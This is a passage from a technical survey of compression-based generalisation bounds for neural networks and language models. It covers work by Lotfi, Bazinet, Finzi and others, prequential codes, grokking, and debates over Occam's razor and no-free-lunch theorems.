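If compressibility accounts for generalisation, damage to the data that hurts prediction should also make networks harder to compress. Lotfi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and a fully connected network, whose structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. Each network had 500,000 weights.

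On the original images, the convolutional network needed a shorter message than the fully connected network to reach a given training error, and its bound was lower. Shuffling the pixels removed this advantage and made the convolutional network's bound worse than that of the fully connected network, which doesn't rely on the layout of the pixels. Shuffling the labels made every bound 100%, whatever the value of D. With a small D the networks couldn't fit the labels, and with a D large enough to fit them the message was longer than the data. The counting argument for coin flips predicts this result.

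Another experiment used networks that respond consistently when an image is rotated. On rotated digits, these networks compressed better than ordinary ones and had smaller generalisation bounds.

They also looked at a popular explanation for why networks generalise, the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Training on the full data set at every step removes that noise, and doing so barely changed the bounds. The best bound on MNIST was 11.55% with the noise and 11.20% without it, and the bounds for one architecture on CIFAR-10 were 74.7% and 75.3%. So the noise isn't necessary for a network to be compressible, at least in these two cases.

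The bounds gave better guarantees for networks with fewer weights, whereas in practice larger networks usually predict better. Lotfi and colleagues suspected that a better compression scheme might reverse the trend in the bounds.

### The network people use

A more basic objection is that all these bounds apply to the compressed network and give no guarantee for the original, which was trained in the usual way and is the one intended for use. Knowing that a compressed network has an error of 20% tells us little about an original whose error is 6%, unless we also know how the two are related.

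Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use a simple relation. If the original network f mislabels an input, then either the compressed network h mislabels it too, or the two give different answers. Hence

R(f) ≤ R(h) + the probability that f and h disagree.

An ordinary compression bound limits the first term. The second doesn't involve the true labels, so anyone can run both networks on unlabelled inputs that neither was trained on and count the disagreements. The exact binomial calculation then turns the count into an upper limit, as it did for Langford's weather rule. The complexity of f doesn't appear in the bound, so f can be any size.

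They tried four kinds of stand-in for h: a compressed network in the style of Lotfi and colleagues, a network trained by Pick-to-Learn (the compression scheme that adds training examples one at a time), a PAC-Bayes distribution over networks, and a network trained on a random subset of the examples. The table shows the resulting bounds on the original network at 99% confidence, averaged over five runs.

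| Stand-in | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset | 1.78% | 17.36% |
| Compressed weights | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-to-Learn | 3.88% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes distribution | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Measured test error of the original | 0.50% | 5.84% |

Bounds that apply directly to the original network were far looser. One based on the size of the network's weights came to 3 × 10⁸ % on MNIST, and one based on dividing the input space came to 87%.

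In the CIFAR-10 row for compressed weights, the compressed network has a test error of 14.95% and a bound of 20.15%. The disagreement term adds another 14.9 points to give the bound for the original network. This bound is loose because the inequality counts every disagreement as a possible mistake by the original, although most must be images that the original gets right and the compressed network gets wrong. The bound for the original can therefore never be lower than the bound for the compressed network, however much better the original is.

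Bazinet and colleagues also used data-dependent priors. Before compressing, they trained the stand-in normally on 20% of the training data for MNIST and on 50% for CIFAR-10. The messages that followed were about 0.03 to 0.04 kilobytes, roughly 300 bits, and they report that the CIFAR-10 network improved only marginally, if at all, after that first stage. The lowest bounds in the table come from random subsets and involve no compression, because a random subset is chosen without looking at the data and the remaining examples are therefore a test set.

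Someone with labels for the 9,000 images in the CIFAR-10 disagreement set could skip the stand-in and test the original network on those images, which would bound its error at about 6.5%. The method is meant for cases where unlabelled inputs are much easier to get than labels. It can also be used without a compression bound. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to 4 bits and certified that the error on product reviews changed by no more than about 2 points.

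*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) applies the stand-in approach to language models. The stand-in uses a pool of P concepts from a larger dictionary, and the number of possible pools replaces the number of classifiers in the bound. Specifying a pool of 1,000 concepts from 10,000 takes at most about 4,800 bits, whatever the size of the model. The bound also adds the measured loss from substituting the stand-in for the model and an allowance for what the pool leaves out.

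### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. This is classification with one class per token in the vocabulary, so GPT-2 has 50,257 classes. Language modelling differs from the setting of the earlier theorems in two ways.

The first problem is that the usual loss for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, has no upper limit, and Hoeffding's inequality needs one. Mixing a small amount of a uniform distribution into the model's prediction fixes this. If a thousandth of the probability is spread evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary, no token gets less than about 1 in 50 million, and the loss is at most about 17.7 nats (units of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits each). The additive bound still holds with the square root multiplied by this range, so the penalty for a given description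 length is much larger than for a plain error rate.

The second is independence. The tokens of one document depend on each other, so only separate documents can be treated as independent draws. Lotfi and colleagues published bounds for language models in 2023 that count whole sequences as examples, and a second paper in 2024, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counts tokens. Counting tokens makes m much larger, but the theorem has to compare each token's loss with its expected value given the text before it. It therefore bounds the loss on a freshly drawn next token after the contexts in the training text, which isn't quite the same as the loss on new documents.

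The two papers also compress differently. The first uses a method called LoRA, which restricts training to low-rank changes to the weight matrices, each the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. It then restricts training further, to a random subspace of those changes. The second uses matrices with a special structure, and also rounds the weights of already trained models.

Rounding to 4 bits was the basis of the next step. In 2025 Finzi and colleagues published *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*. "Compute-optimal" refers to a widely used recipe that trains a model on about 20 tokens per weight. Their bound, without some minor terms, is

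R ≤ R̂ + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C,

where R and R̂ are now average losses per token, V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies. C is the complexity per token. It is the description length times ln 2, plus a small confidence term, divided by the number of training tokens.

With 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is 0.139. For GPT-2's vocabulary, C ln V is 1.5 nats and √2 × √C is 0.5, so the penalty is at least 2.0 nats before adding the term with Σ. A model with a training loss of 3 nats would have a bound somewhat above 5. Giving every token equal probability results in a loss of 10.8 nats, so the bound is informative. But it is loose, since a loss of 3 nats corresponds to a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens and a loss of 5 nats to a choice among about 150. The penalty doesn't shrink as models grow, because the recipe keeps the ratio of tokens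 to weights constant and rounding always takes 4 bits per weight, so the bound can improve only through a lower training loss.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, hold the record for billion-weight models trained by this recipe. Their code describes the training run rather than the weights and takes about 1 bit per weight, which would cut the penalty above from 2.0 to about 0.6 nats. Their bounds were lower than those of an idealised rival, a model rounded to 4 bits with no loss of accuracy. The number of bits per weight also fell as models grew, and if that continues, the penalty goes to zero with scale. At a fixed amount of training data, larger models had lower bounds, the reversal that Lotfi and colleagues had hoped for. The guarantee covers a student model trained to imitate another one, so the objection about the network in use also applies here.

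### Bounds for fine-tuning

Most people who train a language model adapt an existing one to a task. If the original model is public and fixed, the message can be very short because it only has to describe the adaptation.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, studied safety judges, which are models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. Each labelled example consists of a prompt and the answer a fixed system gave to it. They adapted existing judges, such as Llama Guard 3, to four benchmarks with between 792 and 300,567 examples each.

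Ordinary LoRA gave a bound of 100% in every case. Even BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, was too small to give a better one. Its 300,567 labels take only one bit each, while the LoRA adaptations took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits.

Their own version, LoRA-GT, trains as little as one number per layer of the model, which controls the size of a fixed random change to that layer's weights. Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion weights has 32 layers. They round each of the 32 numbers to one of three values, which takes 2 bits per number and 64 bits in total. The receiver also needs the scale, a 16-bit number that gives the size of the change each step represents. Scales are usually stored separately for each layer, which would take 512 bits, eight times as much as the numbers themselves. LoRA-GT uses a single scale for all layers, so the whole adaptation takes 80 bits.

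The shorter description matters most for small samples. Suppose a judge errs on 10% of the 792 examples in the smallest benchmark. With the 80-bit description, the formula that Lamb and colleagues use, which is equivalent to a relative-entropy bound, gives an upper bound of 27% on the judge's true error rate. A scale for every layer would lengthen the description to 576 bits and raise the bound to 59%, which is worse than the 50% error rate of a coin flip.

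On BeaverTails, the bounds for LoRA-GT were between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the judge. The description adds only about one percentage point to these figures, and the rest is the judge's error on the examples, which is somewhat higher than with a longer description. LoRA-GT's test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points above that of ordinary LoRA, mostly because one number per layer can't express as much and only slightly because of the rounding. LoRA-GT had the lowest bound in all 40 combinations of five judges, four benchmarks and two error measures. The length of the adaptation predicted the bound much better than the size of the underlying model did.

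The code length in these bounds counts only the last 80 bits, not the earlier training that gives a judge nearly all of its ability. That training also mustn't have included the examples used in the bound, which is hard to check with public benchmarks. The guarantee no longer applies if the system that produces the answers changes, or if people start sending it different prompts.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study a model that writes solutions to mathematical or programming problems, rather than a classifier in the ordinary sense. A program checks each solution, and training rewards correct ones. The model draws each token from a distribution determined by its own weights, so the randomness in the experiment depends on the model being tested. They remove this dependence by drawing the random numbers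 first, using a standard construction called the Gumbel-max trick. It adds independent noise to the score of every token and picks the token with the highest total, which gives exactly the model's distribution. Given the prompt and the noise, the answer is a fixed function of the model, so the usual argument applies.

For m prompts with g answers each, the true success rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least the observed one minus

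(1 + 1/√g) √((ℓ ln 2 + 2 ln ℓ + ln 2/δ) / (2m)).

With 10,000 prompts, 16 answers per prompt and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy of a 100-bit adaptation is 8 points below its measured accuracy. To get adaptations that short, the method first trains a teacher of unrestricted size, then trains a student with very few trainable numbers to imitate it, and then rounds the student's numbers. Only the student's length counts in the bound, so a large teacher does not weaken the guarantee. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy and compressed nearly 15,000 times better. Over four kinds of task, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the measured accuracy of the adapted model and 9–51% above the accuracy of the model before training, so the theorem certifies that the training helped on new problems of the same kind.

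The description can be even shorter if only the prompt changes. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) treats the prompt as the classifier, and warns that a prior that favours no prompt over another can leave the bound vacuous on small samples. An arbitrary prompt of 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary takes 1,560 bits, and with 1,000 examples the square-root term is 74 percentage points. But a prompt is usually readable text, so a language model can serve as the prior. If it encodes the prompt at 3 bits per token, the term falls to 32 points.

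### Taking the weights out of the divergence

Part of any description of a network's weights is wasted, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 512 units has 512! equivalent orderings, and specifying one takes about 3,900 bits, most of the 5,000-bit budget in the CIFAR-10 example. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, prove that the PAC-Bayes divergence splits exactly into two parts. The first measures how far Q differs from the prior in the functions its networks compute, and the second measures how differently Q and the prior choose among weights that compute the same function. Only the first part is relevant to test error, so the second can be dropped to give a tighter bound. Computing that bound requires the prior probability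 of each function, which is much harder to compute than the length of a file, and the paper does not compute any bounds this way.

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, tries to remove the weights altogether and reports bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% for convolutional networks on MNIST. The proof doesn't support these bounds, which would be lower than the 11.6% of Lotfi and colleagues.

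Vashishtha puts the prior on possible distributions of the data. The training algorithm turns each data distribution into a network, so this prior induces a prior on networks. Vashishtha correctly argues that the divergence between the induced distributions can't exceed the divergence between the distributions on data. To compute the divergence on data, Vashishtha divides the input space into 256 cells and counts how many training images fall into each. Grouping the data into cells can't increase the divergence, so this calculation gives a lower bound where the proof needs an upper bound. The full divergence is infinite, because the updated distribution puts positive weight on the exact training images and the prior puts none.

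The results show the same fault. The penalty is 8.7 points for all six networks, from a linear classifier with 7,850 weights to a network with 4.2 million. It depends on where the images lie, not on their labels. If a large network were trained until it memorised shuffled labels, its training error would be near zero and the formula would give about 8.7%, but its error on new images would be 90%.

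## 2018–2026: code length measured during training

A prequential code sends the training labels in order, encoding each one with the prediction of a model trained on the labels already sent. The receiver trains an identical model, so the code never describes the network's weights and avoids the bits that such a description wastes.

### Sending the labels in order

The sender and receiver both have the inputs and agree on a learning method, including its random numbers. The method assigns a probability to each possible label of the next input. A label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so more probable labels take fewer bits. The receiver decodes the label, and both sides add it to the training data before going on to the next one.

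Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the learner considers four rules: label only even numbers 1, label only odd numbers 1, label every number 1, and label every number 0. The learner discards a rule as soon as a label contradicts it and gives the remaining rules equal weight.

| Input | Label | Rules left before the label arrives | Probability of the correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
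| 4 | 1 | all four | 1/2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | even, always 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | even | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | even | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | even | 1 | 0 |

The five labels take two bits instead of five. The receiver now knows the rule without having been sent it. Naming one of four rules would also have taken two bits.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) presents the prequential code as a practical substitute for the ideal universal code, which would require fitting the model to every possible data set. Retraining a neural network after every label is also too slow, so Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, retrained only after each block of labels and sent the first block uncompressed. The table compares their results with codes that describe the weights. The two "weights only" rows leave out the bits needed to correct the network's errors, so the full messages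 would be longer.

| Code | MNIST, bits | CIFAR-10, bits |
|---|---|---|
| List of labels, no model | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Pruned and rounded network (weights only) | over 400,000 | over 14 million |
| Training in a random subspace (weights only) | over 9,280 | over 92,800 |
| Distribution over weights, with bits returned | 22,200 | 89,000 |
| Prequential code | 4,100 | 45,300 |

The prequential code shortened the CIFAR-10 labels to about a quarter of their plain length, using a network with 93.3% test accuracy. Among codes based on a distribution over weights, the shortest came from a network with only 66.5% test accuracy.

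One reason for the difference is that trained weights carry traces of their random starting values and of the order of the examples. A weight code has to include these traces, while the prequential receiver regenerates them from the shared random numbers. Classical theory predicts no such gap, because for well-behaved statistical models both kinds of code take about ½ log₂ m bits per parameter on top of the noise in the labels. For ten million weights and 50,000 labels, that would be 78 million bits. Blier and Ollivier note that neural networks usually satisfy none of the assumptions behind this result.

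The code is least efficient at the start, when a large network has seen few examples and predicts badly. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than guessing after 1,000 images, but its total code length stayed above that of a plain list of the labels until about 5,000. Switching between models as the data grow shortens the code further.

### Two ways to subtract

After training, the final network could encode the same labels in fewer bits than the sender used. Blier and Ollivier interpreted the difference as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. Two papers from 2026 turned this idea into measurements:

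- Prequential regret is the code length minus the final network's total loss, in bits, on the same training labels. Yang and colleagues use it to measure how complex a trained network is.
- Excess description length is the code length minus m times the final network's average loss on test data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use it to measure how much a network has learned that carries over to new examples.

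In the example with whole numbers, the final rule predicts every label with certainty, so the regret and the excess description length are both two bits. They differ when a network memorises. Suppose 1,000 labels are coin flips, and the network fits each label after seeing it but gives both labels equal probability on new inputs. Encoding the labels takes 1,000 bits and the final training loss is zero, so the regret is 1,000 bits. The test loss is one bit per label, so the excess description length is zero. If the network's predictions on new inputs became overconfident during training, the excess description length could be negative.

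By definition, regret minus excess description length exactly equals m times the gap between test loss and training loss. If the average excess description length is not negative, the average gap is at most the average regret divided by m. Donoway and colleagues prove that the average excess description length is not negative for training methods whose updates never raise the expected test loss. Training too long or with too large a learning rate can violate this requirement.

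Even without that condition, the code length limits test error. The sender encodes each label with a network that has not yet seen it, so the average code length per label equals, in expectation, the average test loss of the networks used. Each misclassified label takes at least one bit to encode, because a network that ranks a wrong class first gives the right class a probability of at most ½. The error rate is therefore at most the loss in bits. For the codes above, this limit is about 6.8% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, where it is no better than guessing. These limits hold on average over training samples and apply to a network picked at random from the sequence. The final networks' test errors were 0.5% and 6.7%.

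Donoway and colleagues use code length for a different purpose, to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability a language model already had or teaches it a new one. Accuracy before fine-tuning can't settle this, because it may be the same in both cases. Teaching a new ability should take more bits than bringing out an existing one. The difference matters for safety, since someone with few resources could bring out a hidden ability with little data.

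Their evidence consists of simplified models of learning. In one, a rule saves one bit per label but applies to only 1% of inputs, so it saves about 0.01 bits per example on average. In another, a task consists of many separate facts, and the learner must see all of them before it can generalise. With 100 facts drawn at random, this takes about 520 examples on average, and the excess description length grows fastest as the learner sees the last facts. Excess description length also jumps early in training as the model learns the required answer format, so they advise scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. They leave measurements on real models to a companion paper.

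Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a similar subtraction to estimate how many bits it takes to learn a particular way of solving a task. They measure the area between the loss curve and the level at which the loss settles. On images of coloured digits, these estimates predicted how the features a network relies on change as the training set grows.

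### From regret to a bound on test error

Yang and colleagues prove that the expected description length of the trained weights is at most the expected regret. They hold the training inputs fixed and draw the labels from their true distribution given those inputs. Training maps each possible list of labels to weights, which gives a probability distribution over weights. The description length of the actual weights is −log₂ of their probability under this distribution. If training is itself random, the sender recovers the bits that this randomness accounts for, so the description length excludes them.

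The theorem requires the interpolation-genericity condition: the final network must give the training labels at least as much probability as would an ideal observer who knew the weights, the inputs and the learning method. They say this typically holds when a network fits its training data and many lists of labels lead to the same weights. The condition fails when the network underfits, or when it memorises so strongly that its weights reveal the labels. They can't check the condition directly, because nobody can compute the distribution over weights.

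If the inputs fully determine the labels, only one list of labels is possible. With no randomness in training, only one set of weights is then possible, so its description length is zero however complicated the rule is. In general, the description length is at most the amount of noise in the labels, because the distribution over weights already incorporates the true relation between inputs and labels. When a complicated rule determines the labels, the regret is still large, but it appears in the theorem's second term, which measures how far the predictions made during coding were from the truth. Without label noise, the condition holds only if the training loss is exactly zero, because the ideal observer is certain of the labels. This is a minor problem, since the inequality can fall short by at most the training loss. The proof would also work with any other code for the labels in place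 of the prequential one.

To get from description length to test error, Yang and colleagues use the PAC-MDL bound for a pool of m training and n test inputs. That bound rules out codes that depend on which inputs are in the training set, as the distribution over weights does. They get around this by having the message also name the split, which takes log₂ C(m + n, m) bits. A further step is needed because the theorem limits only the average description length. By Markov's inequality, the actual description length is at most 2/δ times the expected regret with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Apart from the usual confidence term, the total charge is

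log₂ C(m + n, m) + 2 × (expected regret)/δ bits.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, so specifying which images are in which set takes about 39,000 bits. At δ = 0.05, the bound multiplies the regret by 40. If the final network in the 45,300-bit code had a training loss near zero, its regret would be about 45,000 bits. The regret term in the bound would then be 1.8 million bits, eleven times the length of the list of training labels.

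The bound would be vacuous even if the regret were zero. Suppose the network labels every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. A random split puts all 10,000 errors in the test set with probability 1/C(60,000, 10,000). Because the code can depend on the split, the bound must include the length of a description of the split. This lowers the tolerated probability below that value, so the theorem can't rule the case out. The same calculation works for any m, n and δ. The version of the theorem for randomised training also permits a test error of 100%.

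Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, weight decay, batch size and random seed. Each network trained on a subset of 15,000 images, which arrived in up to 40 blocks of growing size. The regret per label had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss, and also with the gap in error. The best rival measure, taken from earlier work on the same grid of settings, reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error. On CIFAR-100, with 99 networks, the correlations were also above 0.9. Three of those networks had negative regret. Their weight decay was so strong that they had fitted less than a quarter of their training labels.

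Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. The regret per label is the average loss on labels the network had not yet trained on, minus the final training loss. The generalisation gap is the loss on test data minus the same training loss. With 40 blocks, the last one contains about 12% of the images, and the network that encodes them has trained on the other 88%, so encoding that block is an ordinary held-out test. Regret therefore works much like validation, with the advantage that the final network can still train on every example, but the repeated training takes extra time.

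Bounds based on mutual information are closely related to code-length bounds. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky showed in 2017 that the expected gap between test and training error is at most √(I ln 2/(2m)), where I is the mutual information, in bits, between the training data and the learned weights, a measure of how much one could learn about the data from the weights. For weights of finite precision, I is at most the average length of any prefix code for them. An average of 5,000 bits with 50,000 examples gives 18.6 percentage points, as in the square-root bound, but the mutual-information bound holds only on average over training sets. I can be much smaller than the length of any practical code, because it corresponds to the best possible prior for the learning method, but it can be infinite when training is deterministic and the weights are continuous. A later variant avoids this by measuring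 how much one could learn from the weights about which half of a pool of 2m examples was the training set, which can't exceed one bit per training example. Mutual information is also hard to estimate for millions of weights. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, an estimate of it had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error.

### Complexity during grokking

Some small networks memorise their training data quickly, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this grokking, and it lets them compare a memorising solution with a generalising one from the same training run, when both fit the training data perfectly.

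DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tracked the compressed size of the weights through such runs. Their networks learned arithmetic modulo 113, such as addition that returns to 0 after 112. When they compressed the raw weights with an off-the-shelf program, the file size barely changed during training, because random detail dominates the file. They therefore simplified the network before compressing it. An automatic search replaced weight matrices with lower-rank approximations, rounded the numbers, and kept the smallest file for which the network's loss changed by less than a set amount. The file size is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplified network, but not on that of the original weights.

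The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with naive compression. Their size rose while the network memorised and fell when it began to generalise. Networks trained without any regularisation, such as weight decay, never generalised, and their files stayed large. With rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and in some networks their size did not show this rise and fall.

None of the resulting error bounds was informative. For addition, the training set held 20% of the 12,769 possible equations. At 6.8 bits per answer, the training labels take about 17,400 bits. The network has more than 200,000 weights, so a useful bound would require compressing it to less than one bit for every ten weights.

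Later studies found the same fall with other measures. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. They rounded its weights to four levels, split the weight matrices into small blocks, and scored each block by how often small random programs produce it. The score stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply as the network began to generalise. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, extended this kind of score to weights stored with more bits. It fell as networks learned, rose when they overfitted, and tracked the delayed improvement in grokking. Neither score can be used in an error bound, because the formula records which blocks occur and how often but not where, so a receiver couldn't rebuild the weights from it.

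Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, measured how far language models with up to 6.9 billion weights can be compressed at successive stages of training before their loss rises by a fixed amount. They compared this with an estimate of the learning coefficient λ, which describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss shrinks. When they compressed by rounding, the number of bits a model needed rose linearly with the estimate over much of training. They also prove that, if some setting of the weights matches the true distribution, there is a two-part code whose excess length has leading term λ log m, so λ replaces half the number of parameters in the classical formula.

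DeMoss and colleagues proposed that simplification is the central mechanism of grokking. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested this using the effective rank of the weight matrices, roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. Their transformers memorised the training data within 250 steps and reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The steepest fall in rank came about 900 steps after the model reached 95%, regardless of when that happened. They then forced some matrices to have low rank from the start and compared them with controls that had the same factorised form but full rank. No low-rank limit made grokking come earlier on average, and limiting the matrix that encodes the inputs prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs.

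A penalty on rank produced grokking for DeMoss and colleagues, but they combined it with noise and weight decay, and weight decay alone was enough to produce grokking. The newer experiments limit only rank, so they don't show whether some other kind of simplicity causes it. If file size follows the same timing, an error bound computed from the weights would improve mostly after test accuracy had risen.

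## 2023–2026: whether the bounds justify a preference for simple classifiers

Bounds based on description length are tighter for classifiers with shorter descriptions, but whoever designs the code decides which classifiers get the short ones. Because the proofs use only the lengths of the descriptions, they do not prove Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

### Short names for complicated classifiers

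Suppose someone fills a neural network with ten million random weights, which take 320 million bits to store. Before any data arrive, they give this network the one-bit codeword 0 and put a 1 in front of every codeword in the running example's code book. The result is still a prefix code. If the network then makes no errors on the 1,000 examples, the Occam bound on its test error is 0.4%. The tables' codewords are now 21 bits long, which raises their bound from 1.69% to 1.76%, so the most complicated classifier in the code has the best guarantee.

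This guarantee is valid but almost never useful. A random network will probably mislabel about half of the examples, and the relative-entropy bound is then about 54%. Kraft's inequality allows at most 2^20 classifiers to have 20-bit names, and the bound is low only if one of them fits the data.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David present their version of the bound as a formal justification of Occam's razor. But as Sterkenburg points out, they correct themselves a page later, concluding that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The bound requires the language to be chosen before the training sample is seen.

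The observation is older than the 1987 theorem. Sterkenburg quotes Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that simplicity was "only incidental" to results of this kind, since any equally large set of classifiers would give the same guarantee. In 2020 Daniel Herrmann described an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from a small set of classifiers with long descriptions and has a corresponding guarantee. Vapnik, who took Occam's razor to mean using few parameters, called the principle misleading.

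### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, implies that no preference among classifiers is better than any other on average over all problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A learner has tasted six kinds and has to predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible labellings of these two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last. Its average error on the unseen bowls is therefore 50%, whether it prefers simple or complicated rules.

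The theorem doesn't contradict the Occam bound. If the 1,000 labels in the running example are coin flips, the best of the 2^20 tables misclassifies about 42% of them, and the relative-entropy bound on its error rate is 51%.

### The case that real problems are alike

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the theorem has little bearing on practice. Averaging over all labellings gives nearly all the weight to labels that no program can compress, and they think that real labels are very different. To make the connection explicit, they prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If m labels come uniformly at random from C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier has an average loss on them, in nats, of at least

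ln C − (ln 2/m) × (K + 2 log₂ K + log₂ 1/δ + a constant),

where K is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity. A classifier with a lower loss would let a sender encode the labels in fewer bits than almost any random string allows. For 50,000 labels in ten classes and a classifier of 5,000 bits, the limit is 2.23 nats if one ignores the constant, and guessing gives 2.30.

Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether real data are compressible. The program bzip2 compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.4 gigabytes. When they randomly shuffled the data first, the compressed files were 837 megabytes and 9.7 gigabytes, so part of the compression came from the order of the data. If the data had been uniformly random, the probability of compressing either collection this far would have been less than 1 in 10^1,000,000,000.

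These results rule out only uniformly random data, which few people would expect to find in practice. The experiments on labels are more informative. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks in a random subspace, rounded their parameters, and used them to encode the labels of image datasets and of tabular datasets on many subjects. They balanced the classes first, so that a network couldn't save bits by always predicting the most common label. For most of the tabular datasets, the encoding was much shorter than the plain list of labels.

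They also trained a convolutional network, which is designed for photographs, on the tables. Each column of a table became one pixel of a small image, so neighbouring pixels were unrelated. On problems such as predicting flight delays and clicks on advertisements, the compression bound came close to the measured test error. A preference for short descriptions was thus enough to explain most of the network's accuracy on data it was not designed for.

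### Whether language models prefer simple sequences

To test language models, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic expressions, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest expression that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the sequence's complexity, and this preference for simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model.

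GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text. To check, Goldblum and colleagues had GPT-2 networks with random weights generate binary sequences of 100 symbols. They measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 before training, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
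| GPT-2 after training, smallest size | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 after training, largest size | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between coin flips and untrained networks is statistically significant, but it is only about 0.4 symbols out of 98. In a test with sequences of ten symbols, untrained networks produced the simplest ones far more often than coin flips would. Among sequences of 100 symbols, the simplest are too rare to change the average much. Nearly all of the preference for simplicity in the table comes from training on text, which is compressible.

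### One learner for many problems

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a single flexible learner can serve many problems if it prefers simple solutions, although the no-free-lunch theorem is often taken to mean that each problem needs its own learner. In one experiment they mixed the outputs of a small image network, GoogLeNet, and a large one, ViT-B/16. They learned the large network's share of the mixture during training, with a penalty that favoured the small network.

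| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network alone | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| Large network alone | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Mixture | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The mixture matched the better network's test accuracy on two data sets and came within about 3 points of it on CIFAR-100. Similarly, a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term did at least as well as a low-degree one on small samples, and as well as an unpenalised high-degree one on large samples.

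### How large the constant is

A universal preference for simplicity would need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the designer's choices. Kolmogorov complexity still depends on the choice of programming language. Its values in two languages never differ by more than a constant, but that constant can be large compared with the number of labels.

In the image experiments of Goldblum and colleagues, the Python code that defines the network and decodes the message takes about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits, which is 20 times the length of a list of 1,000 two-class labels. On the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, those bits alone would add 37 percentage points to the square-root bound. Reducing this to 10 points would take about 690,000 examples.

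A designer can avoid this increase in the bound by fixing the architecture and the decoder before seeing the data, but the guarantee then depends on that choice. Encoding only the choice of architecture may take few enough bits to leave a useful bound. Goldblum and colleagues mention an image network, close to the state of the art, whose definition fits in 280 characters. At 8 bits per character, this is 2,240 bits, which adds 12 percentage points to the bound on CIFAR-10.

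The constant also has no upper limit. Suppose a new language works like Python, except that every ordinary program begins with an extra 1 and the one-bit program 0 outputs the network with ten million random weights. This is a legitimate general-purpose language. No object is more than one bit more complex in it than in Python, but the network's complexity falls from about 320 million bits to one. The theorem about constants holds for these two languages, so it can't show that Python is the better choice. Most people would call the new language contrived, based on their experience of which programs are useful. Sterkenburg concludes that description length isn't an objective measure of the simplicity of a single classifier.

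### Whether the argument assumes a simple world

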